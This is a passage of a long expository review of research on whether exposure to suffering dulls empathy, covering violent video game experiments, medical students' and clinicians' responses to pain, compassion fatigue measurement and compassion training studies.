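Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, ran an experiment to test whether any dulling lasts. They recruited men aged 18 to 35 who had not played a violent game for at least a year and had never played Grand Theft Auto V. Of the 97 who started, 89 finished.

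Each man came to the laboratory seven times over two weeks and played for an hour each time. The team randomly assigned 45 of them to kill as many characters as they could with a hand-held weapon, amid blood and screams. The other 44 photographed the characters in a version without violence. Both groups earned a cent for every two kills or photographs. The men in the violent group killed 2,845 characters on average. The two versions differed in little except the violence, so a difference between the groups would be easy to interpret.

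Before and after the two weeks, the men lay in a scanner while a second man, secretly working with the team, appeared to receive electric shocks. An arrow showed who would get the next shock and whether it would hurt, and then they saw a photograph of the other man's face. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how painful the shock was for him and how unpleasant they found it to watch. In the second session, at least 24 hours after they last played, they also rated how unpleasant they felt after looking at violent and neutral pictures, some of real scenes and some from the game.

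Participants rated the other man's pain about 56 points higher when the shocks were painful than when they were harmless, and their own unpleasant feelings about 35 points higher. After two weeks, the gap in pain ratings had shrunk by 1.6 points more in the violent group than in the control group, and the gap in unpleasantness ratings by 0.9 points more. Violent pictures were also no less unpleasant to the men who had killed thousands of characters than to the men who had taken photographs.

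The team wanted to know whether such small differences were evidence of no effect or a failure to find one. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The ratings of the other man's pain were 3.1 times as probable if the game had no effect as if it lowered empathy, just past the usual threshold of 3. The figure was 7.7 for the participants' own unpleasant feelings and 6.6 for the violent pictures. In the brain scans, three of six tests of the response to the other man's pain passed the threshold for no effect, and the other three were inconclusive.

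An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, had estimated that violent games lower empathy by about 0.4 of the typical spread between people. Lengersdorff and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of 0.3. They later simulated thousands of experiments like theirs to see how often they would find an effect of that size if it existed:

| Measure | Finds the effect | Inconclusive | Wrongly favors no effect |
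|---|---|---|---|
| Own unpleasant feelings at another's pain | 85% | 14% | 0% |
| Rating of the other's pain | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Unpleasantness of violent pictures | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| Brain response to another's pain | 14% | 56% | 30% |

The team concludes that its ratings were sensitive enough, but this is true mainly of the men's ratings of their own unpleasant feelings. Those ratings are closer to a measure of personal distress than of concern, and nobody in the experiment had a chance to help. So the experiment gives good evidence that violent play did not lastingly reduce the men's distress at another person's pain by as much as earlier studies suggested. It gives much weaker evidence about brain responses and none about whether violent play makes people less likely to help.

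### What the reviewers doubted

eLife published the reviewers' comments on Lengersdorff and colleagues' paper, along with the team's replies. One reviewer asked whether the brain responses were reliable, meaning whether men who responded strongly in the first scan also did so in the second. The team found a correlation of about zero, compared with 0.77 and 0.91 for the two kinds of ratings. They replied, correctly, that a scanner can still detect a change in a group's average when individual scores are unstable, but they agreed that the low reliability had made their brain tests weak.

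The reviewers also questioned whether the men had played enough. Habitual players spend about 16 hours on games in two weeks, more than twice as long as these men did, and may go on for years. The team replied that testing much more violence under the same controls would hardly be feasible. In an earlier experiment, Simone Kühn and colleagues asked people to play the same game for half an hour a day over two months, about 30 hours in all, and also found no significant effect on empathy. However, they did not control how much the participants actually played, or whether the participants did anything violent in the game.

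The reviewers' doubts about the sample may matter most when applying the results to everyday life. Men who have avoided one of the most popular games ever made may find violence so unpleasant that they never learn to enjoy it. One reviewer suggested that people who get a sense of power from killing might become desensitized in a way that these men did not. In reply, the team compared the participants' empathy questionnaire scores with those of 132 other young men and found no sign that the participants were unusually empathetic. But the questionnaire does not measure enjoyment of violence, and being paid to kill characters is different from wanting to.

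In *Empathy*, a commentary on the experiment, Roy and Coll accept these limits but think the results fit growing evidence that violent games alone have little effect on emotional life. Michel-Pierre Coll also worked on Grégoire's experiments, which did find lower ratings of pain, but those experiments tested people only seconds after they saw a clip of someone in pain.

### Violence at home and in the street

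Real violence might dull people in a way that fiction does not, because people actually get hurt and a child in a violent home can't switch it off as a player can a game. Huesmann (2007), a psychologist who reviewed half a century of research on media violence, treats the two as parallel, arguing that violence on screens raises the risk that viewers will behave violently, just as growing up surrounded by real violence does.

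But a child who sees violence can become violent for reasons other than a dulled response. A boy who sees his father hit his mother may learn that hitting works. He may become angry, or come to expect attacks and strike first. He can become violent in any of these ways while still feeling sorry for her.

Studies of young people who have witnessed or suffered violence at home, at school or in their neighborhood show a pattern that looks more like desensitization. Their distress often rises with exposure up to a point and then levels off, and in some groups it is lower among the most exposed. Some long-term studies have found that young people with heavy exposure and little distress behave more violently years later.

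Distress that levels off as exposure rises is easy to mistake for numbing. Suppose that teenagers who have seen no violence score 2 on a ten-point scale of distress, while those who have seen some and those who have seen a great deal both score 6. The most exposed are calmer than they would be if every violent event added the same amount of distress, but they are still three times as distressed as the teenagers who have seen nothing. They might also have reached a limit on what they can feel or are willing to report. To show numbing, researchers would have to see distress fall in the same teenagers as the violence continued.

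These studies also usually measure distress as the young person's own anxiety or low mood. A girl who sleeps well after a shooting in her street may still run to help a wounded neighbor. The link with later violence could also run the other way, because teenagers who get into fights see more violence than those who don't.

When researchers measured exposure to both real and on-screen violence in the same people, they linked real violence to lower empathy and weaker emotional reactions, while screen violence was mostly unrelated to emotional functioning. There were some signs of physical adaptation to screen violence. People who had seen a moderate amount had smaller rises in blood pressure during violent clips than people who had seen little, and in those who had seen a lot, blood pressure rose quickly and soon came down. These are comparisons between people, though, and families and neighborhoods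 with a lot of violence differ from others in many ways.

### Why the results differ

Dose cannot explain why a response falls after 20 minutes of play but not after seven hours, because two weeks of in-game killing should then have had the bigger effect. The unusual sample is not a good explanation either, because Engelhardt and colleagues found the drop after violent play specifically in students with little experience of violent games.

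The time between play and test is a better explanation. Suppose that a violent game lowers a player's response by 20%, and that half of the loss disappears every six hours. A day later, after four halvings, the response is back to almost 99% of full strength, and the remaining loss is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Lengersdorff and colleagues think that the immediate effects may come from stress and mood, which can last for minutes or hours after an upsetting experience. If so, the effects are temporary and need not involve any learning. They wouldn't be drift, though they would still matter to someone who needed help outside the cinema that evening.

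Timing does not explain everything, because the 2021 study of 87 people also tested them straight after play and found no dulling. Even the short-term effect may be smaller or less reliable than the early experiments suggested. Several of those experiments had only about 15 people in each group, and small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking. Meta-analysts disagree about how much this matters. Several have found small but consistent harmful effects on aggression and empathy, while critics attribute those results to selective reporting and biased analysis.

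With existing studies, it is almost impossible to tell whether years of violent games dull habitual players' empathy or whether less empathetic people choose to play them. The pooled correlation between violent games and lower empathy or desensitization is about 0.19, which accounts for roughly 4% of the differences between people. Even if violent games caused all of it, you could predict very little from how much someone played about how they would treat an injured stranger.

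Viewers also seem to distinguish real violence from fictional violence. In the experiment by Lengersdorff and colleagues, participants rated pictures from the game as about 14 points less unpleasant than pictures of real scenes, and violent content increased the unpleasantness more when the scene was real. This held equally for the men who had spent two weeks killing in the game and those who had only taken photographs, so the difference did not depend on violent play.

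## Clinicians: less feeling, but is there less care?

Two weeks of killing in a video game had no detectable lasting effect on how unpleasant young men found another person's pain. Doctors and nurses are a harder test, because the suffering they see is real, it continues for decades, and their patients depend on how they respond to it. According to Brown (2017), most experts seem to accept that medical students lose empathy, especially during the clinical training of the third year.

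### Do medical students lose their empathy?

Much of that belief goes back to Hojat and colleagues' *The devil is in the third year* (2009). They followed 456 students who entered Jefferson Medical College in 2002 and 2004, using the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, the same 20 statements that the Japanese residents rated before and after a night's work. The students completed it on orientation day and at the end of each year. Scores did not change significantly for two years, fell at the end of the third and stayed lower until graduation. The curriculum also shifts toward patient care in the third year, so contact with patients seemed a likely cause. However, only 121 students, about a quarter, identified themselves on all five questionnaires and could be followed individually. The others showed a similar fall as a group.

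Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues, in *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons*, reviewed 18 studies published between 1990 and 2010 and concluded that empathy declines during training, mainly because contact with patients increases. Eleven of the studies were of medical students. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?* reports that ten of these found a decline, while Brown reports nine, including eight from the United States.

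Colliver and colleagues had already objected in 2010 that the falls were minimal and that low response rates could explain them. For example, in a class of 100 students, half might always score 115 on the Jefferson scale and the other half always 105. If everyone replies in the first year, the average is 110. If all the low scorers but only half of the high scorers reply in the fourth year, perhaps because the high scorers are busy with patients, the average falls to 108.3, although no student has changed. Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, found a difference of about that size at Leicester, where students in the clinical years scored 1.82 points lower than students in the earlier years, on a scale that runs from 20 to 140.

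Later research has made the decline look less general. Of the 30 studies in a 2020 review, 14 found a decrease, four an increase, six no change and six a mixture. Another review calculated the size of the changes in 20 studies. Thirteen had found statistically significant differences, but these were small in all but two. Where the students live also seems to matter, since American studies mostly find small falls and studies in the Far East mostly find small rises. Results for residents (doctors in specialist training) also vary by country. *Empathy among Saudi Residents at a Tertiary Academic Center* cites falling scores in the United States, no difference between years in Singapore, and higher scores among senior residents in South Korea.

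Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among chinese medical students*, reported one of the largest recent falls in empathy. They surveyed students at Fudan University in Shanghai each year from 2019 to 2023 and analyzed the 104 who had answered at least twice. Fifth-year students scored 11.57 points lower on the Jefferson scale than first-year students, which is about the typical difference between any two people in the sample. However, the same statistical model adds points for age. Students aged 20 to 22 scored 5.65 points higher than those aged 19 or under, and students aged 23 to 25 scored 12.27 points higher. Students get older as they move through medical school, so both effects apply to them. A student who starts at 18 and is 22 in the fifth year would lose about 5.9 points overall, and one who starts at 19 and is 23 by then would gain 0.7. The real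 decline is therefore probably much smaller than 11.57 points.

*Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays* draws on 3,224 questionnaires from 1,667 students in a six-year course in Lausanne. Jefferson scores rose until the fourth year and then leveled off, with a small standardized effect (0.21). On a separate questionnaire, students' ratings of how well they understood others' feelings (0.05) and how far they shared them (0.06) rose even less. Students also watched 42 short clips of actors and named the emotion each one expressed. Their results on this test improved steadily, which is harder to attribute to flattering self-description. Between 45% and 59% of eligible students replied in each round, so Colliver's concern about who answers applies here too.

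*Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays* also cites a meta-analysis that found significant changes in empathy only when researchers used the Jefferson scale. That scale measures attitudes, so a student may come to agree less strongly that doctors should attend to patients' feelings and still wince at a patient's pain. Something like this may have happened in the research behind the University of Chicago's *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school*. The students' Jefferson results suggested a decline, but on another questionnaire they reported understanding and sharing others' feelings more as training went on. They also became more sensitive to faces in pain.

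If contact with patients wore empathy down, students who met patients earlier should lose it earlier. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* describes an American school where students see patients from the start. Across six classes totaling 493 students, Jefferson scores were either higher at the end of the course than at the beginning or no different. *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise over six years in Spain, where students attended a four-hour workshop in each clinical rotation and wrote reflections afterward. The study followed a single class, so the workshops may or may not have caused the rise. Still, the fall at Jefferson looks more like a feature of some schools and one questionnaire than the usual result of meeting patients.

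### Needles and cotton swabs

Questionnaires rely on clinicians' descriptions of themselves. To avoid this limitation, Yawei Cheng, who later led the study of 100 nurses, published a brain-scanning study in 2007 that compared physicians who practiced acupuncture with people who had no medical training. Both groups watched short clips of hands and feet being pricked by a needle or touched with a cotton swab. In the untrained viewers, the needle clips raised activity in the anterior insula, the cingulate cortex and other areas that also respond to one's own pain. The physicians showed no such rise. They had more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in planning and self-control, and in areas involved in attention.

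Brain scanners track blood flow, which responds over several seconds, so they can't show when the physicians' reaction diverged from everyone else's. Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, used scalp electrodes to find out. They reasoned that if doctors have the usual emotional reaction and then suppress it by thinking, their brains should respond normally at first and differ only later, but if training changes the initial reaction itself, the difference should appear at once.

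They tested 15 internal medicine physicians and 15 other people of similar age and education, using the same kind of still pictures. In the untrained group, brain waves differed between needle and swab pictures about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared, and again after more than a third of a second. Researchers usually link the early wave to automatic sharing of emotion and the later one, the P3, to attention and evaluation. The physicians' waves showed no detectable difference at either point. Everyone in both groups correctly identified which pictures showed pain, but the physicians afterward rated the pain at 3.28 out of 10 on average, while the others rated it at 6.56.

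Decety and colleagues conclude that physicians learn to regulate their response very early. The waves show how early the difference arises, but they don't show that regulation causes it. Physicians who were no longer surprised by needles would also respond weakly from the first moment, and the team acknowledges that familiarity and attention may have contributed. The experiment also doesn't show that physicians cared less. The two groups had nearly the same questionnaire scores for empathic concern (20.9 and 21.3) and for personal distress (12.3 and 13.4), although with 15 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

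The physicians' halved ratings may also have been closer to the truth. Nobody asked the people in the pictures how much the needle hurt, but for most adults a quick prick is probably well below 6.5 out of 10. Acupuncturists have another reason to stay calm, because they see a needle in the skin as a treatment.

### Wounds, handcuffs and written stories

*Healthcare experience affects pain-specific responses to others' suffering in the anterior insula* (2023) avoids some of these problems by using a wider range of suffering. One experiment included 43 female students in Geneva, of whom 15 were first-year medical students, 14 were fourth-year medical students and 14 studied other subjects. The other included 30 emergency nurses from Lausanne with four to 33 years of experience. In the scanner, participants saw hands with wounds or burns, or with a scalpel or syringe against the skin. They also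 saw unpleasant pictures without injury, such as hands in handcuffs or holding a gun, and harmless pictures for comparison. Their only task was to say whether each hand was left or right, so they had no reason to judge the pain.

Pictures of injured hands produced the strongest response in the right anterior insula among students from outside medicine, a weaker one among first-year medical students and the weakest among fourth-years. The response to handcuffs and guns did not fall with training and tended to rise. Nurses with longer service also had a weaker response to injuries, but not to the other unpleasant pictures. This is evidence against general numbness or exhaustion, which should have weakened both responses.

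Students from outside medicine also took longer to tell left from right when the hand was injured, but injuries slowed the fourth-year medical students much less. That smaller effect would be useful in an operating room. It also brings back the doubt about whether the insula's signal reflects shared pain or only how striking a wound is.

The team used two whole-brain activity patterns that earlier researchers had developed to detect when someone is looking at another person's pain. One relies heavily on the insula and also responds when people feel pain themselves. The more medical training the students had, the less well this pattern distinguished injured hands from healthy ones. The other pattern draws on a wider network and doesn't respond to a person's own pain. It distinguished the hands equally well regardless of the viewer's experience. So experienced clinicians' brains still register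 that someone is hurt, but apparently with less of the response they would have to an injury of their own. In the four steps from need to help, this would leave noticing intact and lower the gain, at least in affective empathy. It doesn't show what happens to concern, because feeling for a patient may not depend on this response.

The experimental results are less consistent than that summary suggests. Reading stories about people in pain produced a weaker insula response in medical students than in other students, but the nurses' response to the stories did not vary with experience. As a group, the nurses showed no clear insula response to injuries, perhaps because it had faded before their fourth year of work. The groups were small, and selection may explain some of the difference, since first-year medical students already responded less than other students although they can't have seen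 many patients. The researchers advise against interpreting their results as a loss of empathy.

### Has the response dulled, or do clinicians control it?

A clinician may respond less because the sight of injury has lost its force, through habituation. Or she may have learned to regulate her emotions, for instance by turning her attention to what she has to do, in which case the feeling is still available but she doesn't let it develop. If control comes first, it could also become so automatic that she no longer knows she is doing it. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

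| Situation | If the response has dulled | If clinicians control it |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar kind of injury at work | Strong response | Weak response |
| Brain areas used for self-control | No busier than in other people | Busier at the sight of pain |
| A long run of painful pictures | Further fall, unless the response is already at its lowest | Little change |
| A request to let the feeling come | Response stays weak | Response returns |
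| The end of an exhausting shift | Response as weak as before, or weaker | Response returns, if control takes effort |

The prefrontal activity in Cheng's physicians supports the idea that clinicians control their feelings, as do some results from her 2017 study of nurses. When they imagined the patient in hospital, nurses with longer service had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to controlling negative emotions. Nurses with more of this activity found the pain less unpleasant, and the activity statistically accounted for part of the link between longer service and milder reactions. But the location of brain activity is weak evidence of which mental process is taking place. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is also active when people plan, and a nurse working out how to dress a wound may have no feeling to hold back.

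A third possibility is that experienced nurses may react to an injured patient partly as a chance to do something they are good at. Among the same nurses, the putamen, which helps to process rewards, was also more active in those with longer service, and those with more activity there again found hospital pain less unpleasant. The link between service and putamen activity disappeared once the team accounted for nurses' feelings of low achievement at work, a component of burnout. If this interpretation is right, the discomfort side of a care drive could weaken while the reward side grew, and nurses would still have a reason to help patients.

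*Resisting repeated exposure* (Jia, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 18 physicians with 18 people outside medicine. The physicians had more than five years of clinical experience and relatively low trait empathy scores. Everyone took a test of empathy for pain before and after viewing repeated images of people in pain. The physicians' early brain waves suggested that they inhibited the first emotional reaction, as in the 2010 experiment. However, their pain ratings did not differ from those of the other group, so the earlier gap of more than three points does not appear in every sample.

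The groups differed in the late positive potential, the slow wave that was relatively smaller in lay people who had repeatedly seen intense pain. Its change from the first test to the second depended on whether the viewer was a physician and whether the picture showed pain. Jia and colleagues interpret this as evidence that experienced physicians' empathy can resist repeated exposure. The control explanation predicts a steady response, but the physicians' response could also have been steady because it had little further to fall. That would require very durable habituation. In the worked example, the nurse's gain recovers overnight and still falls by more than half each day after years on the ward. Physicians who had habituated in that way should have reacted less and less to the new pictures. The result therefore somewhat favors the control explanation, but it is a three-way interaction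 found in two groups of 18 and needs to be replicated.

Choshen-Hillel and colleagues found that medical residents in Jerusalem reacted less to pictures of people in pain after a 26-hour shift. If clinicians had to make an effort to suppress their feelings, fatigue should have made the residents react more. Either their control no longer took effort or exhaustion weakened the reaction in some other way.

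Experienced nurses were calmer about pain in hospital but not at home. They may be regulating their feelings at work, but they may also have habituated to pain only in that setting. The fourth test in the table would be the most direct. Researchers could ask experienced clinicians to look at a patient as they would at their own brother and see whether the response comes back. If it does, the clinicians still have the capacity to respond.

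### Do clinicians help less?

The most important thing to a patient is whether the doctor or nurse still helps. In *La perception de la douleur d'autrui chez les professionnels de la santé*, Coll (2016) found that health workers who saw people in pain offered more help than people without clinical experience did. The health workers also had more activity in prefrontal regions associated with regulating emotion. Coll did this work in Philip Jackson's research group in Quebec, which also ran the experiments on repeated exposure to painful faces.

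Coll concludes that repeated exposure leads people to regulate their feelings more, and that this lets clinicians help more. His evidence comes from two separate experiments, one testing the effect of repeated exposure and the other comparing clinicians with people outside the profession. Neither followed anyone from before training to years afterward, so clinicians may have been more helpful before they saw any patients. Their professional duty to help and their knowledge of what to do could also explain the difference. Being willing to help during an experiment takes less effort than getting up for the fifth time in a night, so the result may not carry over to clinical work.

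Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weaker response to pain makes people unhelpful. If it did, the health workers should have offered less help, or at best the same amount. In Batson's terms, they may have felt less distress but no less concern.

Training sometimes lowers students' distress without lowering their concern for others. *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* reports on 336 students who filled in the same questionnaires in their second and fifth years. Their average score for personal distress fell from 9.86 to 9.19. Empathic concern went from 18.87 to 19.25, a rise small enough to be chance, and the tendency to take another person's point of view rose from 17.77 to 19.18. The fall in distress is slight, but an overall empathy score could easily have hidden that distress fell while the other two scores did not. The pattern may differ at other schools.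 *Trajectories of medical students’ empathy nowadays* cites research by Quince and colleagues in which the emotional side of empathy declined, though only in men, while understanding of others held steady.

### Willing to help, but with too low an estimate

A doctor can be willing to help and still do too little because he underestimates the patient's pain. In the emergency department comparison, nurses rated pain on average about a point and a half lower than the patients did, on a ten-point scale.

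Suppose a ward gives a stronger painkiller to anyone whose pain is 7 or more. A patient's pain is 8, but his kind and attentive nurse estimates it at 6.5. She brings him the weaker drug, sits with him for a while and believes she has done what he needed, but he is still in pain. If she asked him to rate his pain and used his number, he would get the stronger drug, even if she cared no more than she does now.

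Decety and colleagues say that calmer doctors may underestimate their patients' pain. They also warn that the way people control their feelings matters. Deliberately hiding an emotion can disrupt the conversation, weaken rapport, raise blood pressure and make the person remember less of the encounter. A surgeon who has come to see a wound as a problem to solve may avoid these effects, but one who is upset and keeps a blank face may have all of them, and his patient may find him cold.

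Clinicians' empathy seems to matter to patients. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?* notes that it can reduce patients' pain and make them more satisfied with their care. *Empathy among Saudi Residents at a Tertiary Academic Center* also links it to better clinical outcomes and fewer complications. But that paper defines empathy mainly as understanding the patient, conveying that understanding and intending to help, and explicitly distinguishes this from feeling. Benefits from this kind of empathy would survive a loss of shared feeling if the doctor still listened and the patient could tell. Such links can also arise in other ways, because a doctor with enough time for each patient can be more attentive and make fewer mistakes, and patients who are getting better may think more warmly of whoever treated them.

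## Exhaustion in caregivers: compassion fatigue, burnout and empathic distress

Exhaustion is a different explanation from habituation for why caregivers' empathy declines. The idea is that caring for people who suffer uses something up, so a nurse who has cared for too many has too little left for the next. Exhaustion should make a ward harder to bear, whereas habituation should make it easier. A doctor who stays calm at the sight of a wound and treats it well is not exhausted, but a nurse who is exhausted may feel worse at work every month while caring less about her patients.

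### Three conditions under one name

This exhaustion is usually called compassion fatigue. Graves, Joyce and Hegazi (2022), in *From Empathy to Compassion Fatigue*, trace the term to 1992, when Joinson used it for a form of burnout in the caring professions. Charles Figley, who studied psychological trauma, then attributed the condition to empathizing with people in distress, which he said harms the empathizer's own mental and physical health. He called this the "cost of caring". Graves and colleagues also quote a stronger definition, in which prolonged exposure or self-sacrifice leaves a person unable to love, nurture or empathize with someone who suffers.

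According to *Understanding compassion fatigue among social workers* (Wu and Lu, 2025), the term "compassion fatigue" caught on partly because it sounded friendlier than "secondary traumatic stress". Secondary traumatic stress is the distress that comes from dealing with another person's trauma. As a result, people now use "compassion fatigue" for conditions that have little in common. A social worker who has nightmares about a client's abuse has secondary traumatic stress. A colleague who dreads work because of her caseload may be burnt out. A third, who no longer cares what happened to the client, has lost compassion but may not be distressed.

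Researchers mostly measure compassion fatigue with the Professional Quality of Life scale. Carers rate how often each of 30 statements was true of them in the past month, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Ten of the statements cover burnout and ten cover secondary traumatic stress, and together these measure compassion fatigue.

The burnout statements cover feelings such as being trapped by the job, worn out by it or bogged down by the system. The secondary trauma statements cover frightening thoughts, jumpiness at sudden sounds and avoiding reminders of what clients went through. Only one of these 20 statements comes close to measuring compassion. Carers who often think of themselves as very caring get a lower burnout score for it, but it records their opinion of themselves and not their response to a patient. A nurse who sleeps well and likes her hours but has stopped minding what happens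 to her patients would score low for compassion fatigue, even though the term fits her best.

The two halves of the score, burnout and secondary trauma, also relate differently to the satisfaction nurses get from helping. *Factors influencing compassion satisfaction and compassion fatigue among nurses* surveyed 323 nurses in one hospital and found that those with more burnout got much less satisfaction (a correlation of −0.77), while those with more secondary trauma got only somewhat less (−0.39). So a nurse can be troubled by her patients' stories and still find the work worthwhile, and a combined total would hide the difference.

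### Why published rates run from none to three-quarters

Lv, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and risk factors of compassion fatigue in gynecological and obstetric nurses*, pooled 15 studies with 6,799 nurses and found moderate to severe compassion fatigue in 77.6% of them. Graves and colleagues cite a rate of just over 50% for nurses in general. But in the hospital with 323 nurses, none had a high score for burnout or secondary trauma.

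Much of the gap comes from the rule that turns a score into a diagnosis. Scores on each part run from 10 to 50, and the nurses in that hospital averaged about 22 on both. The study called a score high if it reached 42 and moderate if it reached 23. Other studies call the top quarter of scores high. Applied to the same nurses, these rules give very different rates:

| Rule for counting a nurse as affected | Burnout | Secondary trauma |
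|---|---|---|
| A score of 42 or more | 0% | 0% |
| A score of 23 or more | 46% | 45% |
| A score in the group's top quarter | about 25% | about 25% |

A nurse reaches the cutoff of 23 if her answers amount to "rarely" on seven of the ten statements and "sometimes" on the other three, which is a low threshold for an illness. The cutoff is also close to the average, where many nurses have similar scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 25 of the 323 nurses scored exactly 23 for burnout, so raising the cutoff by one point would lower the rate by about eight percentage points.

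*The prevalence and associated factors of compassion fatigue* illustrates the third rule. Of 186 pediatric intensive care nurses in China, it classed 24.2% as high in burnout and 31.7% as high in secondary trauma, using cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles. When such a cut-off comes from the same group of nurses, about a quarter of them will always count as high, however well or badly the group is doing. A hospital can then use the rate to compare its nurses with each other, but not to learn how many need help.

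Rates also depend on what researchers count. Wu and Lu describe a survey of 363 child protection workers in the United States, about half of whom had high or very high compassion fatigue, although their risk of burnout was considerably lower. *Prevention and Management of Compassion Fatigue in Clinical Nurses* attributes the spread in published rates to differences in people, workplaces, questionnaires and cut-offs, and advises against relying on any single estimate. The 77.6% figure suggests that many obstetric nurses report some strain, but it isn't evidence that three-quarters of them have stopped caring.

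### Whether compassion is what tires people

Sinclair and colleagues argued in a 2017 review that the term "compassion fatigue" is misleading. They pointed out that the standard scale does not measure compassion and that no research had shown that the most compassionate carers were the most likely to suffer from compassion fatigue. They thought researchers should study work-related stress instead. According to Graves and colleagues, Ledoux, who criticizes the idea that caring harms the carer, proposes that compassion fatigue occurs when something obstructs care.

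Suppose two nurses each look after ten patients in severe pain. One can relieve nine of them, while the other, on a ward with too few staff and a slow pharmacy, can relieve three. If compassion or the sight of suffering wears people down, the two should tire at the same rate, since they see the same suffering and may feel equally for their patients. If Ledoux is right, the second nurse should tire much sooner.

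Defenders of the concept reply that compassion fatigue is related to burnout but distinct from it. They attribute burnout to a conflict between worker and employer, and compassion fatigue to the worker's relationship with the patient. Wynn compared how authors use the two terms and concluded that burnt-out people feel tired, people with compassion fatigue feel drained, and time off helps burnout more than compassion fatigue. Meadors and colleagues found that measures of compassion fatigue, secondary trauma and burnout overlapped a great deal, but each also varied in ways that the others did not explain.

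The defenders' best evidence comes from a study of 236 social workers in New York after the attacks on the World Trade Center. Those who took part in the recovery work had more secondary trauma but not more burnout. So contact with other people's disasters can harm helpers regardless of whether their job is unpleasant. However, secondary trauma is a set of symptoms such as bad dreams and jumpiness, and a social worker who cannot stop thinking about a survivor may be suffering because she still cares.

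Sinclair's criticism is stronger against the scale than against the idea of compassion fatigue. Studies that use the scale don't measure compassion, so they can't show whether it wears out.

### Sharing pain and wishing someone well

The neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer accept that empathy can exhaust people, but they attribute the exhaustion to empathic distress, their term for personal distress. In *The Compassionate Brain* (Klimecki and Singer, 2017), they explain that sharing someone's suffering can lead to either this distress or compassion. They have suggested "empathic distress fatigue" as a better name for what tires caregivers.

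Their view predicts that training people to share pain should make them feel worse, while training them in warm concern should not. Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues tested the second prediction in *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, comparing 28 women who learned a form of meditation with 30 who learned a memory technique. The meditation group spent a six-hour day picturing someone they loved, noticing the warmth they felt and then extending it to themselves, a neutral person, a difficult person and finally strangers. The memory group learned to remember lists by placing each item along an imagined route through Zurich. Both groups then practiced at evening classes and at home.

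Before and after the training, the women watched silent clips in a scanner. The clips were 10 to 18 seconds long and came from news footage and documentaries. Half showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and half showed people walking or talking. After each clip, the women rated their empathy, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings from 0 to 10. The researchers used a new set of clips for each scan so that the women could not get used to them.

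After compassion training, the women reported more pleasant feelings than before, even while they watched people in distress. Their unpleasant feelings did not change, although the team had expected them to fall. Neither kind of feeling changed in the memory group. During the distressing clips, the compassion group also had more activity than the memory group in brain regions associated with reward and affection, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. So compassion training added pleasant feelings without dulling the women's reaction to suffering, unlike forms of self-control that aim to reduce distress.

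A second experiment tested both halves of the prediction. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), Klimecki and her colleagues trained one group of women first to resonate with other people's feelings and then in compassion, while a second group took two memory courses. After the empathy course, the women felt worse when they watched the distressing clips, and activity rose in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, which often respond to other people's pain. The memory group did not change in this way. The compassion course then reversed the rise in unpleasant feelings, increased pleasant ones, and raised activity in a separate set of regions that included the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

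### What the training experiments leave open

The results fit the theory, but the test was narrow. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the second experiment had 25 women in the empathy and compassion group and 28 in the memory group. Each course took one day, plus home practice that varied widely and had no detectable link with the results. The team did not assign the women at random, and the memory group was on average three years younger. All were healthy volunteers who had not meditated before, so the experiment doesn't show how an intensive care nurse would respond.

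The women always learned empathy before compassion, so their mood may have recovered partly because they had stopped practicing empathy. A third group that learned compassion first would help to settle this. If compassion protects people, that group should be less upset by the empathy course than the women who took it first.

The instructions may also have shaped the answers. In the first experiment, the team encouraged the women to use what they had learned while they watched the clips. A woman who is told to apply the warmth she has spent a day practicing knows what result the researchers hope for. Likewise, people trained to share distress can be expected to report more of it.

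Most importantly, neither experiment measured exhaustion. Feeling worse during a clip of a few seconds is different from being exhausted after six years on a cancer ward. The theory also assumes that repeated distress builds up into fatigue, which these experiments didn't test.

Helping has received less attention than mood. *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (2011), from the same research group, compared women trained in compassion with women trained in memory, and the compassion group later helped more in a computer game. Only that group reported feeling more compassion. But positive mood rose after both courses, so some of the improvement in mood may come from spending a pleasant day learning something with other people.

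### Longer and larger training studies

The ReSource project, which Singer also led, lasted nine months and included 332 people aged 18 to 55. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, she describes three modules of three months each. They trained attention, emotional skills such as compassion and gratitude, and the ability to see things from another's point of view. Participants practiced daily with an app and met teachers every week. According to Singer, compassion rose most after the emotional module, which was also the only one to increase altruistic behavior.

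*Differential benefits of mental training types* compared participants' ratings of their own compassion after the modules with ratings from people who took only the tests. Over the whole project, ratings rose more with the emotional module than with no training, attention training or, by a small margin, perspective training. But three cohorts took the emotional module at different times, and only one gained significantly more than the untrained group over the same months. That cohort gained about five times as much as the one that gained least, so the benefit seems to depend on who is training and what they practiced beforehand.

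Some of the gain in compassion may not depend on practicing compassion. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023), one group meditated alone on their breath and attention, another took turns with a partner describing difficult moments and moments of gratitude, and a third waited and did the partner exercise later. Compassion for others rose in all three groups, by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. These gains are small, and meditating alone produced about as much as the partner exercise, which was designed to bring people closer together.

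### A month of other people's misfortunes

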